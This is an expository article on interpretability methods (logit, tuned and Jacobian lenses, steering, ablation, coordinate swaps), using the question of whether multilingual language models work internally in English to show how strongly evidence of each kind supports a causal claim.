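# From lens readouts to causal claims: choosing which interpretability hypotheses to test, and how strongly to state them

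## What a lens readout is and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. One of its quickest tools is a lens, a short calculation that turns the numbers inside a language model into a ranked list of words. The list often contains words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when a model states how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" may appear in a list taken partway through the computation. The list alone doesn't establish that the model first identified the animal and then recalled a fact about it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a lens shows what someone can decode from a model's internal state, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers alter the internal state and check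 whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It processes them in a series of steps called layers, then outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

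At each token position the model keeps a vector, 1,600 numbers long in this version of GPT-2. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as a code for the token at that position, and every layer computes an update and adds it:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and F_ℓ is that layer's update. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part comes from MLP blocks, which transform the information already at the current position. Below, "activation" means the value of the residual stream vector at one layer and one position.

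After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the "norm" in the formulas below) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token. This gives a score for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Training forces only the final vector to be compatible with the unembedding, and the lenses differ in how they treat earlier vectors.

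### Three lenses

The simplest treatment is to pretend that an intermediate vector is already the final one. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post, tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This amounts to assuming that all later layers add nothing. The readouts were typically nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses of the right part of speech, then good guesses at the next token well before the final layer. The post offers two reasons why the method can work. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a model can easily learn to leave the coordinate system alone, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees success, because a model could rotate the vector at every layer and compute exactly the same outputs, yet its readouts would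 be gibberish. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the method shows only some of what is going on.

Other models bore the worry out. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on two of them, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer:

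tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

They left the model unchanged and trained the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. This corrects the coordinates but makes intermediate concepts harder to see. If a model works out "Mars" on the way to "red", the training favors a map that produces "red" as early as possible, which pushes "Mars" down the lens's ranking.

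The third lens dates from July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the effect of a small change: nudge the activation at one position, and see how the final residual stream moves at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that records such effects, with each entry giving the movement of one output number per unit of change in one input number. The J-lens uses the average of many of them:

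J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ]

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average E runs over source positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and about 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens of text resembling the model's training data. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. In practice, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the next-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noisy artefacts to the readouts.

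Building the lens takes most of the computation, but it happens only once per model. Each prompt requires one backward pass (the operation that computes derivatives) for every dimension of the residual stream. After that, a readout takes a single matrix multiplication. Fewer prompts are often enough. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that his group built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts.

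*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face site, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on another open model, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. Under the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. This is one prompt, and the result of a systematic comparison depends on what one counts as success.

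### Why the Jacobian is an average

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word and the way that prompt uses the concept. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, for example, a nudge towards "France" in the middle layers would raise the score of "Paris". In a prompt about languages, the same nudge would raise the score of "French". Averaging over a thousand unrelated contexts largely cancels these context-specific effects and leaves the activation's tendency to make the model write "France" itself, now or later.

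Nanda argues for taking derivatives rather than fitting a line from intermediate activations to final ones, because a fitted line picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including things that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative concerns an infinitesimal change, too small to set off that further processing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best-fitting line when the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the output is a smooth function of the activation. The two methods can still differ in practice, because real activations are not Gaussian and the output of a transformer, the architecture of all these models, also depends on other positions. The fitted line's slope includes what those positions contribute, whereas the derivative holds them fixed. The tuned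 lens differs further because it targets only the immediate next token.

Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position influences each later one, and a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, so the average mostly reflects those pairs. Some of them were positions acting on themselves or their close neighbours, which prepares the next token or two. The others involved a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. "Now or later" therefore mostly refers to the next token or two, plus any influence that passes through those few positions.

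All of this averaging happens when the lens is built, before anyone looks at a prompt of interest. It fixes J_ℓ from generic text and favours no particular hypothesis. Each lens readout then comes from one activation at one layer and one position. A researcher may average again to summarise many readouts, for example by reporting the share of prompts in which a word reaches the top ten. In that case, the choice of prompts, positions and words can determine the result. The two kinds of averaging are easy to confuse because both involve about a thousand prompts.

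### One readout, and what lies behind the ranking

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply." While the model counted to five, the J-lens readouts contained words for counting and for progress through the count, such as "halfway" and "done". The words "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" appeared near the top. In the last few layers, the readouts switched to the next token of the count.

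Some of these words are more informative than others. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" are close associates of "introspect", which is in the prompt, so they may reflect little more than the model having read that word. "Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the output, which suggests that the model keeps track of its place in the count. But the user chose which words the display tracks, and the readout does not show whether any later step depends on "halfway".

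The switch at the end is part of a general pattern. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth and find workspace layers from about 38 to 92. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise. In the workspace layers, the same words tend to stay at the top of the readout from one position to the next. In later layers, the readouts are mostly the next token.

The ranking has a simple geometry. Each vocabulary token has its own direction in the residual stream, its J-lens vector, and these vectors are the rows of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the vector for a word w with the final rescaling included:

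d_ℓ(w) = J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w

Here u_w is the word's row in the unembedding and Γ holds the learned gains of the final normalisation. The score of w is the inner product of d_ℓ(w) with the activation, divided by a factor that is the same for all words, so words with larger inner products rank higher.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as only the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with nonnegative coefficients. Any real activation is then the sum of its nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounts for a small fraction of the variance in the residual stream, and never more than 10%.

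### Steering, ablation and the coordinate swap

The same vectors that give a readout also provide ways to test it. Steering adds a multiple of a J-lens vector v to the activation, h + αv. Ablation removes the activation's component along v:

h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

The coordinate swap exchanges one concept for another. Let v_s be the vector of the source word and v_t that of the target word, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The swap then takes two steps:

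c = V⁺h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two coefficients that best express h in terms of v_s and v_t, and σ swaps these coefficients. The part of h orthogonal to both vectors does not change.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows what each operation does. Take v_s = (1, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and point partly the same way, as the vectors of related words often do. Let the activation be h = (4.6, 0.8). The coefficients are c = (4, 1), because 4·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 0.8). Exchanging them gives (1, 4), so σ(c) − c = (−3, 3). Multiplying this by V gives (−1.2, 2.4), and adding the result to h gives the patched activation, (3.4, 3.2). The scores below are inner products with the two vectors.

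| Operation | Activation | Score of source word | Score of target word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.6, 0.8) | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Steering: add 2·v_t | (5.8, 2.4) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Ablation of v_s | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Coordinate swap | (3.4, 3.2) | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Steering towards the target word also raised the source word's score, which remained the higher of the two. Ablating the source word also removed most of the target word's score. Only the swap exchanged the two scores cleanly. The swap would not have changed a third dimension at right angles to both vectors.

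A swap changes the activation by (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s), so the size of the change depends on how much more of the source than of the target the activation contains. If the source word's vector is barely active, the swap does little, and Gurnee and colleagues report that this was true of most of their failed swaps. Researchers can multiply the change by a factor to strengthen it.

Two experiments from the same work show these operations in use. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer. When the researchers swapped Soccer for Rugby at all token positions, the model named rugby. In the other, the researchers told the model they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and steered with the vector for "lightning" across the user's message. The model did not mention lightning until it described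 what it had detected. This timing matters because a steering vector that simply forced the word out would have done so throughout the reply.

A claim about a particular prompt needs an intervention on that prompt, even with the J-lens, because the causal effects used to construct it are averages over generic text. Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after an ablation does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route. A drop in performance is ambiguous too if the ablation damaged neighbouring concepts, as it did in the table. Nanda expects the J-lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating along an imperfect vector removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also pushes harder along the part of the vector that is wrong.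 Experiments therefore need control interventions of the same size in other directions.

### What the J-lens cannot show

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of their method, the most basic being that the lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. Nanda adds that a model that splits numbers into digits may well have a direction for twenty-two but no single token that names it. The Anthropic team's partial remedy, the template lens, derives vectors for about 12,700 common words from passages that stop just before each word, but the team says it inherits some faults of the tuned lens.

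A readout also lists concepts without showing how the model relates them. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, you can't tell from the list whether the model has attached the eight to the legs or the legs to the spider, so any such links are supplied by the reader.

There are also lists that nobody can interpret. Gurnee and colleagues say these are the exception in the workspace layers, but they have not measured how often such lists occur and do not know the cause. It could be noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. Figures seldom include these lists, so a collection of striking readouts is probably not representative.

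The readouts from roughly the first third of the layers may be noisy because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to read what they hold. Yan and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. They found that on Qwen3-8B the error of the linear approximation shrinks as the layer approaches the output, so the lens is least accurate in the early layers. This makes early readouts untrustworthy, but it doesn't show that those layers hold anything to read. A small independent check on another model, Minerva-7B, is also consistent with noisy early readouts. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the J-lens with the logit lens prompt by prompt. In the early layers, the J-lens alone made a detection on 6 prompts and the logit lens alone on 4, which looks like noise. In the workspace layers, the split was 4 to 0 in favour of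 the J-lens, though a fair coin would give a split this one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight.

### From readout to claim

A prompt of 128 tokens, read at 25 layers, yields 3,200 ranked lists, and a researcher can find a few words somewhere among them that seem to support almost any explanation. Nanda therefore rates the J-lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less so for validating them. After a readout, the researcher first uses aggregates and baselines to choose which hypotheses to test, and sets aside some prompts that played no part in forming them. Next, steering, ablation or a swap must change the output in the predicted way while control interventions do not. The researcher then measures task accuracy with and without the intervention to see whether the effect holds across a whole set of items and whether the model still works at all. Only then does the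 researcher word the claim, and how strong it can be depends on how many of these steps the hypothesis has passed.

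## Does the model work in English? What each kind of evidence permits one to claim

When a language model trained mostly on English translates a French word into Chinese, a lens applied to its middle layers often ranks the English word first. Researchers have since used other probes, patching, steering, and a J-lens swap to test the popular claim that the model thinks in English and translates at the last moment. Each kind of test supports a different claim, but none so far supports this one.

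### The original study

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta whose training text is 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then "fleur" (flower), leaving the model to supply 花. The researchers applied the logit lens to every layer at the last token before the answer, recorded the probabilities of 花 and "flower", and averaged them over 353 such prompts. They also had the model repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, with 139 prompts for each task.

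On translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word rose sharply around the middle and then declined, and the Chinese word overtook it with a spike in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama-2 showed this pattern.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts rather than the words of any language, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens because the training data contained so much English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English. They also measured how closely the activations line up with the rows of the unembedding, relative to how closely those rows line up with one another. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the figure stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese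 replaced English in the readout. Throughout the English-looking layers, then, most of the activation pointed in directions that barely affect the next-word scores, and the logit lens cannot detect those directions.

### Rival explanations

Northeastern University's *Week 1*, an interpretability course page, sets this result as an exercise in experimental design. English may be the model's internal working language, the unembedding may be so biased towards English tokens that it turns almost any activation into English, or the result may be an artefact of tokenization, the way text is split into tokens.

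Tokenization matters because the lens reads one token at a time. Llama-2 splits "nuage", the French for cloud, into pieces, and the lens can only detect the first piece, "nu", which also begins other words. Wendler and colleagues tested Chinese using only words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. English still came first on translation and gap-filling, so tokenization can't fully explain the English lead, though it may contribute. When the model repeated a word, Chinese rose alongside English, whereas German, French and Russian, which have far fewer single-token words, rose after it. Llama-2's training data contained slightly less Chinese than German, so the amount of text doesn't explain why Chinese rose earlier than German.

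The lens readout contained the right English word, which a crude bias in the unembedding would not explain, because it would raise "table" as much as "flower". A subtler bias still could. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects the vectors for one word in two languages to overlap heavily and to differ mainly in a language component. If the English vectors are also slightly longer, their scores vary more from one activation to the next. A top-k list keeps only the highest scores, so it favours tokens whose scores vary most.

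Suppose an activation carries the meaning "flower" but no information about language, and 花 scores 10. If the unembedding row for "flower" makes the same angle with the activation as the row for 花 but is 20% longer, "flower" scores 12. After the softmax, that gap of 2 makes "flower" about seven times as likely as 花. The lens would rank the English word above 花 even though the activation contained no English.

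To test whether the English comes from the activations or from the logit lens, researchers can read the activations without the unembedding. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's activations at each layer, then calculated which distribution best matched a new activation. On open-ended exam questions, this method found less English than the logit lens did, especially between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. So the logit lens itself accounts for some of the English. But the Gaussian method can confuse a language with its script, and it sometimes favoured a language that was neither English nor the language of the task, so its readings aren't ground truth either.

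The tuned lens also showed less English, but this is weak evidence because the lens is biased towards the final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens for that reason.

Using the logit lens, Bayazit and colleagues found that English competes strongly with the target language in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus. The latter two models have better multilingual abilities. The models might differ in their working language or in how strongly their unembeddings favor English. Comparing them does not separate these explanations, because a model trained on a more even mix of languages probably has a less English-biased unembedding too.

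### Patching and steering

Testing whether the model uses English requires changing the activation and observing what happens. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They gave Llama-2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and did this for 200 pairs of prompts.

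When any of the first dozen layers was patched, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Patching a layer from 12 to about 16 made it answer "lemon" in Italian, and patching a later layer made it answer "book" in Italian. Patching in the middle range therefore changes the output language without changing the concept.

Dumas and colleagues then averaged the activations for one concept across several languages and patched in the average. If the model kept a separate version of "book" for each language, the average should represent the concept poorly. Instead, Llama-2 translated it better than before, and the result held in six other models. They take this as evidence for concepts that belong to no language. The result counts against a separate concept for each language, but less clearly against the model working in English, because if the model had already converted every source word into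 something English, the average would be English too.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for a difference between languages. They first had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. They then computed steering vectors for a topic from sentences in five languages. They counted steering as successful if the model's sentence contained the target word without stuttering or nonsense. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in.

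This is better evidence for an English bias than the readouts are, because the source language should make no difference if the concepts are fully language-neutral. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make key decisions in a space closest to English. Another possibility is that models handle English best, so English sentences just give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

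An ablation experiment also suggests that the model works in English, but the result is similarly ambiguous. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompts that ask for "love" in Spanish, French and German. Ablating the component for the output language changed the top answer from "Amor", "Amour" and "Liebe" to the English word. The model seems to default to English when it lacks information about which language to write. This is consistent with English as the working language, but equally consistent with language-neutral concepts that happen to lie near English tokens.

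### One swap: 大 becomes 长

The J-lens allows a more targeted edit. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), and the model answers 大 (big). In the middle layers, the lens shows "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 (long).

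On this prompt, an edit along the vectors for English words controlled an answer in Chinese. Later layers therefore use the direction that the readout comes from. It is less clear whether the model used anything specifically English. If the vectors for "big" and 大 overlap as much as Nanda expects, the swap also exchanged part of the 大 vector for part of the 长 vector.

The edit replaced the model's solution, and later layers expressed the replacement in Chinese. The model did not solve the question again with the new concept, since 长 ("long") is not the opposite of 小 ("small"). Two-hop questions are a harder test because the model must use the swapped concept to work out something further.

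A useful comparison is to swap the Chinese vectors at the same layers. If that works as well as the English swap, the swaps give no evidence that the model works in English rather than Chinese. When Nanda's group repeated the multilingual tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese company's model, it used the Chinese token for the concept and the token for the answer as baselines. Nanda counts both the readouts and the swaps as replicated. He still sees several ways the multilingual results might be spurious, and suspects that Chinese models use a mix of Chinese and English.

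### Pearl's ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often present one kind of evidence and make another kind of claim. They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which places causal questions on three rungs. The lowest rung is for questions of association, about whether A goes with B. The second is for questions of intervention, about whether changing A changes B. The highest is for counterfactual questions, about whether changing A would have changed B in a particular instance. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

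Their worked example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. Suppose an activation h predicts whether the model will refuse, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where y is refusal. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier might influence both h and y. Now suppose researchers set the activation to a chosen value, written do(h := h̃), and the refusal rate changes. They can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals). The counterfactual question is which change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. An answer applies only to that run.

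Counterfactual claims, the top rung, are a little odd for language models because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, as in the swap to 长. Nobody can rewind a patient's illness and withhold the drug. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable at present, since such claims require an account of what else stays fixed. They leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual. In the Chinese example, the observed result is that exchanging these components changes the answer to 长. Saying that the model would have answered 长 if it had arrived at "long" by itself goes further, because such a model would probably differ in other ways too.

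A table in the same work lists common leaps from evidence to claim, and most of them are easy to make when asking whether the model works in English. Someone who reads "flower" in the middle layers may conclude that the model computes with it, which mistakes decodability for use. Someone who finds a route through English-like activations may call it the only route, although others may exist. Someone may also treat the J-lens vector for "big" as the model's whole concept of bigness, when the concept may occupy several dimensions.

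Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. That figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which some of the papers' authors may not have intended.

### Which prompts, and which metric

An intervention experiment typically establishes that two averages differ:

E_(x∼p)[ p(y | do(h := h̃), x) ] ≠ E_(x∼p)[ p(y | x) ]

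Here x is a prompt, p is the distribution the researcher drew prompts from, and y is the outcome the researcher chose to measure. The result may change if p or y changes. Dumas and colleagues found that, on translation prompts, the model determines the output language at an earlier layer than the concept. They point to parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite order. Both findings can be right, but neither supports a general claim about how multilingual models work.

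The choice of outcome limits the claim in the same way. Schut and colleagues counted a steered sentence as a success if it contained the target word and was coherent, so we can't tell from their result whether English vectors also produce the most natural German. An average can also hide prompts where the edit did nothing or had the opposite effect.

### Sufficiency and necessity

An activation is sufficient for an answer if putting it in place produces the answer, and necessary if the answer would not have appeared without it. Patching can test either property. To test sufficiency, researchers copy an activation from a successful run into a failing one and check whether the answer returns. To test necessity, they copy in the other direction and check whether the answer disappears.

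A model may have several routes to the same answer, so activations that can change an answer may not be necessary for producing it. Suppose a model can get from 小 ("small") to 大 ("big") through activations close to English, and also through associations between Chinese words. Inserting "long" into the first route might be enough to change the answer, yet the model could still answer 大 with that route blocked. An experiment that only inserted concepts would not reveal the second route.

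A coordinate swap mixes the two tests because it removes "big" and adds "long" in one step. If the answer changes to 长, the added component alone may have caused the change. To find out whether "big" was necessary, a researcher would ablate "big" and "bigger", add nothing, and check whether the model still answers 大. But if the English and Chinese vectors overlap, the ablation also removes some of 大, so losing that answer would not show that the English part was necessary.

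Joshi and colleagues treat strict necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, so an average drop after ablation does not establish it. They still recommend testing in both directions as a practical step, which seems right. If ablating the English components left the answers intact, that would show that the model can do without them on those prompts.

### Edits that push every answer the same way

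An intervention can also produce the predicted answer for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in tests of introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The researchers added a concept vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it processed a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, yes or no. After they adjusted for the model's initial preference for "no", accuracy reached 97.3% for strong injections at the earliest layer.

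They then made the same injections before factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the earliest layer and highest strength, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection was a general push towards "yes". This push was too small to overcome the initial preference for "no", which was 3.96, so without the adjustment the model would still have favoured "no" on average.

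Hahami and colleagues also asked questions that a push towards "yes" would not help the model answer. When the model had to identify which of ten sentences had received the injection, it was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. This shows, as the yes-or-no question could not, that the model has some sensitivity to these injections, at least in the early layers. Earlier work reported that larger models passed controls with unrelated questions, so the artefact may not affect every model.

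The big-to-long swap needs the same sort of control. A researcher could apply it to Chinese prompts unrelated to size, such as a question about the colour of snow. If 长 rises as much there, the swap merely promotes that word.

Two patching studies include such a control. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) takes questions that the model gets wrong in another language and copies in activations from the same question in English. It also copies in activations from unrelated English prompts with the same correct answer. Promoting the answer word cannot explain the difference between the two success rates. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares patches from the matching item with patches from a randomly chosen one. If both have the same effect, the item's content is not responsible for it.

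### Discovery, justification and publication

In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which concerns the grounds for accepting it. The origin of a hypothesis, whether a dream or a striking readout, is no reason to believe or reject it. Lens readouts can serve either purpose, depending on the claim. The averages that Wendler and colleagues reported justify a claim about what the logit lens can decode, but for the claim that the model uses English, they are mainly a good reason to run an experiment.

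You don't need much training to notice the difference. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research, tried the logit lens on their own prompts. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student asked the model to complete a series of male and female pairs ending in "pilot", and several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model predicted "co", presumably for "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw conclusions about the model's general behaviour from this. When the researchers asked what they would want in a tool, several students described a causal test without prompting. PatchLens, the browser tool that came out of the workshop, therefore lets people patch activations as well as read them.

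One argument for requiring researchers to provide causal evidence before they publish is that caveats get lost. Wendler and colleagues gave a qualified answer about concepts biased towards English, but the reading list on Northeastern University's course page credits them with showing that models "often pivot through English", though the page then questions that conclusion. Another argument is that passing a causal test is harder than finding a readout that fits the hypothesis.

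On the other hand, the 2024 study contained no intervention, yet it led directly to the patching experiments. A strict rule would have delayed both the study and the experiments. Interventions also take substantial resources, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, and a poorly controlled one can be worse than an accurately reported readout. The yes-or-no introspection test, a causal experiment with 97% accuracy, would have satisfied the rule.

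Some researchers, including Nanda, prefer to judge interpretability by whether it succeeds on practical tasks rather than by whether it explains the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to the real task only if the test rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use.

A more sensible requirement is that the evidence match the sentence. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose a script, describes its logit lens results as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence". *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) calls its own "suggestive rather than causal". Claims worded like that need no intervention, whereas a claim that the model works in English does. Applied to this case, the requirement gives the following:

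| Stage | Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single readout | "flower" ranks first while the model translates "fleur" into Chinese | At this layer, on this prompt, the logit lens gives more probability to "flower" than to 花. |
| Aggregate | Wendler and colleagues: 353 translation prompts, three model sizes | On these translation prompts, the logit lens finds the English word in Llama-2's middle layers before the Chinese one. |
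| Second probe | Bayazit and colleagues: the same activations without the unembedding | How English the middle layers appear depends on the probe as well as the model. |
| Patching | Dumas and colleagues: 200 prompt pairs, then averages across languages | On word translation, Llama-2 7B can use a concept averaged over languages, and a patch can change the output language without changing the concept. |
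| Steering | Schut and colleagues: vectors from five languages, four models | On these prompts, vectors from English sentences generally steer the models best, even when the output is in another language. |
| Single swap | Gurnee and colleagues: "big" for "long" | On this prompt, exchanging components along English-word vectors changes the Chinese answer from 大 to 长. |
| Controlled swaps and ablations on held-out prompts | Would need the English edit to beat the Chinese one, unrelated prompts to stay unchanged, and ablation to remove the answer | On prompts of this kind, the model relies on components closer to English than to the output language. |

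## Choosing which readouts to test: aggregates, baselines and held-out prompts

Swaps and ablations take effort to design and run, so researchers can test only a few of the words in a lens readout. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives, some from errors in the method and some from people misreading it. Even a striking word may therefore be a false positive. It is a better candidate for testing if it appears more often where the hypothesis predicts it than where the hypothesis is false, and if the difference holds up on new prompts.

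### How often a word appears by chance

Suppose a researcher reads a 60-token prompt at 25 layers and looks at the top ten words in each of the 1,500 cells. The vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the lens picked ten tokens at random in every cell, a given token would be in any one list with probability 10/100,000. The probability that it appears somewhere in the grid would be

1 − (1 − 10/100,000)^1,500 ≈ 0.14

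So a particular word would appear by chance in about 14% of prompts. But researchers seldom look for just one word. If any of 20 words would have seemed to support the hypothesis, at least one of them would appear in about 95% of prompts.

Adding prompts doesn't solve the problem by itself. Over 40 prompts, a token would appear in five to six on average, but about 67 of the 100,000 tokens would appear in 14 or more, so someone who scanned the lists for recurring words would find dozens.

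The problem is worse in real readouts, because tokens are neither equally likely nor independent. Commas, "the" and other common tokens can reach the top ten on almost any prompt, so 14% is far too low a benchmark for them. The model's last step contributes to this by adding to each token's score its own constant, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a correlation of 0.656 between that constant and the token's log frequency. Words related to the topic are also more likely to appear than unrelated ones, and they are the ones a researcher will find meaningful. A prompt about a court case will probably bring up "guilty" whether or not the model is working out a verdict.

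Cells are not independent, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers give similar lists. If the 1,500 cells were 150 blocks of ten identical cells, a random token would appear in only about 1.5% of prompts, but each time it would fill ten cells in a row, which looks like strong evidence on a heatmap. Prompts depend on one another too. If a researcher writes 40 prompts from one template, a word that the template happens to trigger may appear in all 40, and that count is closer to one observation than to forty.

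### Aggregates

An aggregate reduces these grids to one number per token. Each of the usual ones leaves something out.

| Aggregate | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | Prompts in which the token reaches the top ten in at least one cell | Whether it appeared in one cell or hundreds, and that longer prompts give it more chances |
| Share of positions | Token positions at which it reaches the top ten in the chosen layers | Whether those positions come from many prompts or from a single long one |
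| Best rank | The token's highest position in any list | Every cell but one. In 1,500 random cells, the best rank would average about 67 out of 100,000 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | The average of 1/rank | Whether the token ranks fairly high everywhere or first in a few places |
| Mean score | The average of the token's score before the softmax | Whether other tokens scored higher, since an increase may apply to the whole vocabulary |

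A token that always ranks second has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5. A token that ranks first on half the prompts and very low on the rest has about the same score. In the second case, there may be two kinds of prompt that the researcher should analyse separately.

The share of prompts can hide a similar split. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the J-lens identified 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B seemed to hold information that its answer left out. But 18 of them were questions with a false premise, so the paper's causal claims cover only questions of that kind.

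Researchers often pool several words into one count. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a list of words for falsity, with 15 in English and 35 in Chinese because readouts from Qwen models come in both languages. At each generated token and each layer they read, the researchers counted how many of the top ten tokens were on the list, then averaged over the response and the facts they tested. Pooling catches a concept that appears under several names, but the average doesn't show which words produced it. This list includes "confusing" and "misunderstand" as well as "false", so unclear text might raise the count as much as untrue text.

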